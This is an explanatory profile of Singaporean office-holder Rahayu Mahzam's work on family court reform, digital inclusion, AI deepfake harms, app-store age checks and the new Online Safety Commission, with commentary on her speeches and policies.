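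Rahayu's half carried out proposals that a committee of officials and court representatives published in 2019. In her *Second Reading Speech by Senior Parl Sec, Mdm Rahayu Mahzam on Family* (2023), she illustrated the main change with the case of "Ms C". A court had granted Ms C, her father and her sibling protection orders against her abusive mother. Over three years, the mother filed close to 15 applications against them, including more than five to cancel the orders, and each time the family had to take leave from work and face her in court.

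The bill let a judge bar a person like the mother from filing again without permission if a further application would probably lack merit or harm a child. This rule is milder than the one in the capital cases bill, because a family judge has to decide that a particular person needs the restriction, whereas every prisoner who has exhausted the appeals in a capital case must ask for permission first.

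Other changes gave judges more control over the case:

- **Orders nobody requested.** A judge could, for example, let a child keep seeing a parent until the dispute was settled, even if neither parent had applied for this. Many people in family cases have no lawyer and do not know what to ask for.
- **Limits on cross-examination.** A judge could restrict questioning in circumstances set out in the court rules, such as when it was likely to intimidate a vulnerable witness.
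- **Interviews with children.** New rules could state expressly that a judge may talk to a child directly. Rahayu cited a 2016 case in which a judge had interviewed three children aged 11 to 13 and then given them more time with their mother.

Each power could lead to unfairness, and Rahayu addressed some objections in the speech. She accepted that repeated applications are not always an abuse and that cross-examination is fundamental to testing evidence. Judges would have to hear everyone affected before making an order nobody had requested, and an interview would not suit every child.

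The opposition MPs who spoke supported the bill but criticised it partly for what it left out. Perera, in *On the Family Justice Reform Bill*, wanted courts to be able to order wives to maintain former husbands who earned much less or had stayed at home, even if the men were not incapacitated. Louis Chua raised the problem of divorced parents who cannot agree on a child's schooling. Sun (2023) replied in *Closing Speech by Ms Sun Xueling, Minister of State for Ministry of* that her ministry would keep studying maintenance for men and that parents should preferably settle schooling between themselves.

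Parliament passed the bill that day. In June Rahayu explained it to lawyers in a signed newsletter article, *A Note from Senior Parliamentary Secretary for Law* (2023). Its theme was therapeutic justice, the idea that family courts should help people to heal and move on. In September 2024, Theresa Tan reported in *Courts to get more powers to protect children in divorce cases* (2024) that the judges' new powers to block applications would not begin until later that year. Rahayu had left the Ministry of Law almost four months before that report.

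## What has she done and said as Minister of State since 2024?

Rahayu became a Minister of State on 15 May 2024, the day Lawrence Wong's first government took office. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *Changes to Cabinet and Other Appointments (May 2024)* (2024), she left the Ministry of Law, stayed at the Ministry of Health and returned to the Ministry of Communications and Information after two years away. On 8 July that ministry became the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI). It kept responsibility for media and information policy, so Rahayu also speaks in Parliament about libraries and archives.

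Two reshuffles have since left her in both posts. The first followed the 2025 election and took effect on 23 May that year. The Prime Minister's Office's *Changes to Cabinet and Other Appointments (May 2025)* (2025) lists four promotions and nine new office-holders. The second took effect on 27 July 2026. The Prime Minister's Office's *Changes to Cabinet and Other Appointments, and the Renaming of the Ministry* (2026) lists five promotions, including that of Sim Ann, Rahayu's former co-chair at the Sunlight Alliance, to minister. Jasmin Lau, who had also been a Minister of State at MDDI, became a Senior Minister of State there. Rahayu has spent more than two and a half years at her current rank, longer than at either of her earlier ones.

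### Her share of the work

The minister, Josephine Teo, had three junior office-holders at MDDI in May 2024. Janil Puthucheary also looked after GovTech, the agency that builds the government's digital services, and Tan Kiat How looked after the feedback unit REACH. Rahayu was the most junior. *Guest of Honour*, a biography from the Singapore International Cyber Week conference, gives her fields as protection from online harms and digital inclusion, which means helping everyone to get online and use digital services.

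Teo has usually presented the rules for technology companies. In the March 2025 budget debate, she explained the regulations on social media and app stores, and Rahayu then spoke mostly about what schools, families and users could do. A year later, Rahayu announced some of the rules herself.

The biography lists healthcare financing, healthy living, and child and maternal health as her areas at the Ministry of Health. On 5 December 2026 she spoke at a dialogue held by Fertility Support SG, a non-profit group. She said that couples having fertility treatment need a wider network of support as well as subsidies, according to *Rahayu* (2026), a report published the next day in Berita Harian, Singapore's Malay-language daily.

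### Digital inclusion in 2025

Rahayu's first budget debate as Minister of State was on 7 March 2025. Her *Speech by MOS Rahayu Mahzam at the Committee of Supply Debate 2025* (2025) began with people who could not afford to get online. One scheme had given over 20,000 low-income households subsidised broadband, a device or both since 2023. Another had given low-income older people over 15,000 mobile plan packages, some including a smartphone.

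Digital skills lagged behind access, as they had in 2022. Two in three Singaporeans had the basic skills for everyday tasks online. The SG Digital Office had trained more than 370,000 older people since 2020, nearly three times the total she had given three years before. This time she also gave some evidence of how older people used their skills, with 96% of them communicating online in 2023, up from 87% in 2017.

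The new subject in the speech was generative AI, which produces text, images or sound on request. The ministry would add it to its basic-skills training for adults, and public libraries would let visitors try it. Schools would get hands-on lessons called AI for Fun, in which primary pupils make a digital storyboard and learn that these tools can be biased or make things up. About 60% of primary schools and 40% of secondary schools were to start the lessons that year. Rahayu said generative AI was useful but could not replace learning or original thought.

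She also spoke early on about deepfakes, which are images, videos or recordings made or altered with AI to show something that did not happen. She said deepfake nude photos cause real damage and are unacceptable. About 74% of Singaporeans had come across harmful content online in 2024, which she blamed on "bad actors and bad behaviour" rather than technology itself. She doubted that the social media bans and age limits other countries were considering would work, because people would always find ways around them.

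On 25 September she spoke in the debate on the President's Address, which sets out the government's plans for a new term. Her *Speech for the Debate on the President’s Address by MOS Rahayu Mahzam* (2025) described Ng Choon Hwee, a 70-year-old man with a visual impairment whose phone reads the screen aloud. If a banking app's makers have not labelled its controls properly, he hears only "button" or "image" and cannot find his account balance.

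The ministry had just updated its design standards so that government services would work with such software, but those standards do not cover banks. For private companies, she described milder measures in 2025: encouragement, joint workshops and a free tool for testing websites.

She promised that services would be "digital first" but not digital only, with counters and paper vouchers for people who preferred them. The share of older people who could find information online had risen from 53% in 2020 to 72% in 2024. On online harms, she said the government would open an Online Safety Commission the next year. It was also studying age assurance (checks on a user's age) in Britain, the European Union and Australia.

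### AI and sexual images

She gave her fullest statement on the misuse of AI at a symposium on online sexual harms on 23 February 2026. In her *Opening Remarks by MOS Rahayu Mahzam at the Online Sexual Harms* (2026), she said that AI had made these harms much easier to commit, because offenders no longer needed technical expertise or sophisticated tools, only an innocent photograph and a simple text prompt.

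She gave two examples. In January 2024, people used Microsoft Designer, an image-making tool, to create sexual pictures of the singer Taylor Swift. In early 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, to alter photographs of adults and children, most often by replacing their clothes with bikinis. Grok could also post the result straight to the user's account, which Rahayu said made things worse. After a worldwide backlash, X stopped Grok's account from producing images of women and children in revealing clothing. She expected people to misuse other tools in the same way.

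The Grok example does not fit well with what she said in 2025 about bad actors. The people typing the prompts were to blame, but X's design let them do more harm than they could have done if the chatbot had refused such requests, or at least not published the pictures.

Rahayu then listed what the law could do. Amendments in 2022 had let the regulator block the worst content and issue codes of practice, and an Act passed in November 2025 would help victims, including those of some deepfakes. But she said legislation was "not a silver bullet". Enforcement is difficult, and a child can get around an age limit with an adult's account or a VPN, which hides a user's location.

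She therefore put much of her emphasis on community groups and families, with parents setting boundaries, talking with their children and reporting harmful material. In her ward, Bukit Batok East, a charity had just held sessions for families on a child's first device. This is sensible help for a child who is learning to use the internet, but it does little for someone whose ordinary photograph a stranger has altered, because good habits cannot prevent that.

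### Age checks and the Grok exchange

A week later, in the budget debate of 2 March, Rahayu said that designated app stores would have to check users' ages from the end of that month, to stop under-18s from downloading unsuitable apps (*Speech by MOS Rahayu Mahzam at the Committee of Supply Debate 2026*, 2026). Designated services are those the regulator has singled out for its safety codes. MDDI planned to extend the checks to designated social media services and would give details later in the year. It was still studying social media bans and whether video games needed safeguards.

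She compared the checks to a shop asking for identification before selling alcohol. Public opinion had probably helped, as over half of the parents who responded to a 2025 ministry study wanted more government support, including stronger laws. Her objection from the week before still applies, because a child can use a borrowed account to get around an age check as easily as a ban. But shops check ages even though some teenagers still get alcohol, and a rule that stops most children may be worth having.

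He Ting Ru, an MP from the opposition Workers' Party, asked what the government was doing to protect children on social media. She pointed out that people could now use AI to produce sexual and violent content in real time and at scale, and cited the Grok pictures.

Rahayu replied that the regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), was "engaging X on the issue". She noted that X had already taken some measures worldwide, and said the government would not hesitate to take social media services to task if they broke their code of practice. The ministry was also studying whether AI chatbots needed their own safeguards.

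This answer acknowledged a problem but gave He no information about whether X had broken the code, what IMDA had asked the company to do, or by when. It also relied on a code for social media, which seems to cover Grok because the chatbot is built into X. A chatbot with its own website is neither a social media service nor an app store, and that gap may be one reason for the separate study.

Rahayu did not discuss how companies should test AI systems in this speech or in her other main speeches of 2025 and 2026. Her ministry, MDDI, says that testing standards are still developing. It relies on guidelines and on tools such as AI Verify, the government's toolkit, which helps companies test AI systems but does not by itself require them to do so.

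### Schools and official records

In the same speech, she said the government would extend the AI lessons by offering all schools a coding programme with AI skills built in from 2027. Fifty-eight teachers had attended the first run of a technology fellowship. One of them, a history teacher at Jurong Secondary School, had his pupils use AI to "interview" Chinese migrant labourers of the past and turn the results into podcasts.

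Speaking in Malay, Rahayu described Langkah Digital, a programme she had launched the month before to help Malay/Muslim Singaporeans gain confidence with AI. It had already held 12 events for over 400 people. Some events covered tools such as ChatGPT, and others covered how to write better prompts.

In the same speech, Rahayu argued against a freedom of information law proposed by Fadli Fawzi, another Workers' Party MP, under which the government would automatically declassify its records and release them after 25 years. She said that countries with such laws still make exceptions, and that the laws can make government more opaque because officials stop writing sensitive things down. She quoted Tony Blair, whose government passed Britain's law and who later called it dangerous. She said Singapore should value transparency that leads to good governance, not "transparency for its own sake",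 and that researchers could already ask to see particular records.

The worry that officials will avoid keeping written records is serious, but it is weaker against Fadli's proposal. Blair was complaining about a law that can expose recent discussions while ministers still have to defend them. Records released after 25 years will seldom embarrass anyone still in office. Requests for particular files also help most when a researcher already knows the files exist.

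She had taken a similar position in March 2025, when the opposition MP Gerald Giam asked whether the government was behind some surveys he had seen. Rahayu could not say, because the pollster had not named its client. She confirmed that MDDI runs regular polls on scams, the media and people's news habits. She said the government publishes findings when this is useful but considers some unsuitable for release.

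### The ASEAN roundtable

On 15 April 2026 Rahayu opened a meeting in Singapore for the human rights commission of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states. In *MOS Rahayu Mahzam’s Opening Remarks for Singapore’s ASEAN Intergovernmental Commission* (2026), she described Singapore's approach as a mix of legislation, public education and collaboration. She again named AI deepfakes as a new kind of harm, along with scammers who use AI to impersonate people convincingly across borders.

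She said that over 80% of residents in a 2025 survey had reported encountering harmful content. The figure for the year before was 74%, but it came from a different survey, so the comparison is unreliable. She also cited a 2023 study by SG Her Empowerment, a charity that runs a support centre for victims. Nearly 80% of Singaporeans in the study felt uncomfortable sharing their views on controversial topics because they feared being attacked, and over 60% had censored themselves or cut back their activity online. These findings connect her two fields at MDDI, because people who are afraid to speak online are not fully included even if they have good broadband.

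### How a victim gets help from the Online Safety Commission

The Online Safety Commission opened on 29 June 2026. Parliament passed the law behind it on 5 November 2025, according to the Ministry of Law's *Online Safety Commission and Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act 2025*. The Commission is meant to get victims help faster. Lee and Koh (2026) reported in *New Online Safety Commission opens its doors to help victims* that platforms had previously taken four days or more to respond to victims. The Commission has about 40 staff under Francis Ng, the Commissioner of Online Safety.

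For now it handles five kinds of harm: harassment, stalking, doxxing (publishing someone's personal details to hurt them), the abuse of intimate images, and image-based child abuse. Eight more will follow. The Ministry of Law's *The Online Safety Commission Begins Operations on 29 June 2026* (2026) describes the procedure:

1. A victim of harassment or stalking first reports the content to the platform. If the platform has not dealt with it properly within 24 hours, the victim can go to the Commission. Victims of the other three harms can go there at once.
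2. The victim files a free report on the Commission's website, with a description and evidence such as links or screenshots. A parent can file for a child, and anyone else can do so with the victim's written permission.
3. If the Commissioner has reason to suspect an online harm, he can issue a direction to the person who posted the material, the administrator of the group or the platform. He may tell them to block access to the content or restrict the offender's account.
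4. Anyone who fails to comply with a direction commits a crime.
5. People affected by a decision have 14 days to ask the Commissioner to reconsider it. If they are still dissatisfied, they have another 14 days to appeal to a separate panel, for S$200.

The Commission has no deadline for its own decision, although each direction sets one for its recipient. "Reason to suspect" is a low threshold, so the Commissioner can act before anyone has proved the case. Victims need this, but he will sometimes block material that turns out to be lawful. The main protection against such mistakes is the appeal panel, which is independent of the Commission, though the Minister for Digital Development and Information appoints its six members.

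A victim who wants compensation must go to court. The Act creates new grounds for suing the person responsible, the administrator or the platform. Before suing a platform for failing to act, the victim must send it a formal notice. According to Lee and Koh, large platforms then have six hours to deal with intimate or child-abuse images that show private parts, 24 hours for other intimate or child-abuse images, and 48 hours for everything else. If the claim succeeds, the court awards at least S$5,000 for each image, but a platform is liable for at most S$500,000 per case. A victim can ask the Commission for help identifying an unknown offender.

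The case of Renae Cheng, a 31-year-old content creator, illustrates the problems the agency faces. For two years she had dealt with AI-generated TikTok videos of a stranger kissing and groping her, AsiaOne's *Online Safety Commission offers hope, but victims want process simplified* (2026) reported. The man who made the deepfake lived overseas and also sent her rape and death threats. A Singapore court may struggle to reach him, but the Commissioner can direct TikTok to block the videos. If the Commission classifies such a video as harassment rather than intimate image abuse, the victim has to go to the platform first.

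### The first months, and a law for children

The Commission had seen around 200 cases by late July. Koh (2026) reports in *Young victims of doxxing among 200 cases S’pore’s Online Safety Commission* that two victims were children whose phone numbers and photos someone had posted online. The total passed 500 within two months, or about eight a day. Zachariah (2026) found in *500+ reports in 2 months* that most involved doxxing or harassment. Ng also told her about a case of sextortion (blackmail with sexual images) that involved AI.

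According to *Online Safety Commission received over 500 reports in first two months* (Sardar, 2026), more than 90% of the reports that the Commission referred to platforms had been resolved. This is encouraging, but the figure covers only those referrals, and "resolved" does not necessarily mean that the content was removed quickly.

Rahayu played a modest part in the launch. Teo and Edwin Tong, now Minister for Law, spoke about what the new system should achieve, while Rahayu credited the survivors who had told their stories and the community groups that had worked with the government.

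Her next task was a law to protect children online. On 4 July she met young people to hear their views, which she said would help shape the law. Berita Harian's *Rahayu* (2026), a report of 5 July, quotes her as saying in Malay that they knew all about online dangers, privacy and false information, and were far more sophisticated than "we" had expected. Teenagers this knowledgeable may need less protection than their parents think, but they are also the most likely to get past an age check.
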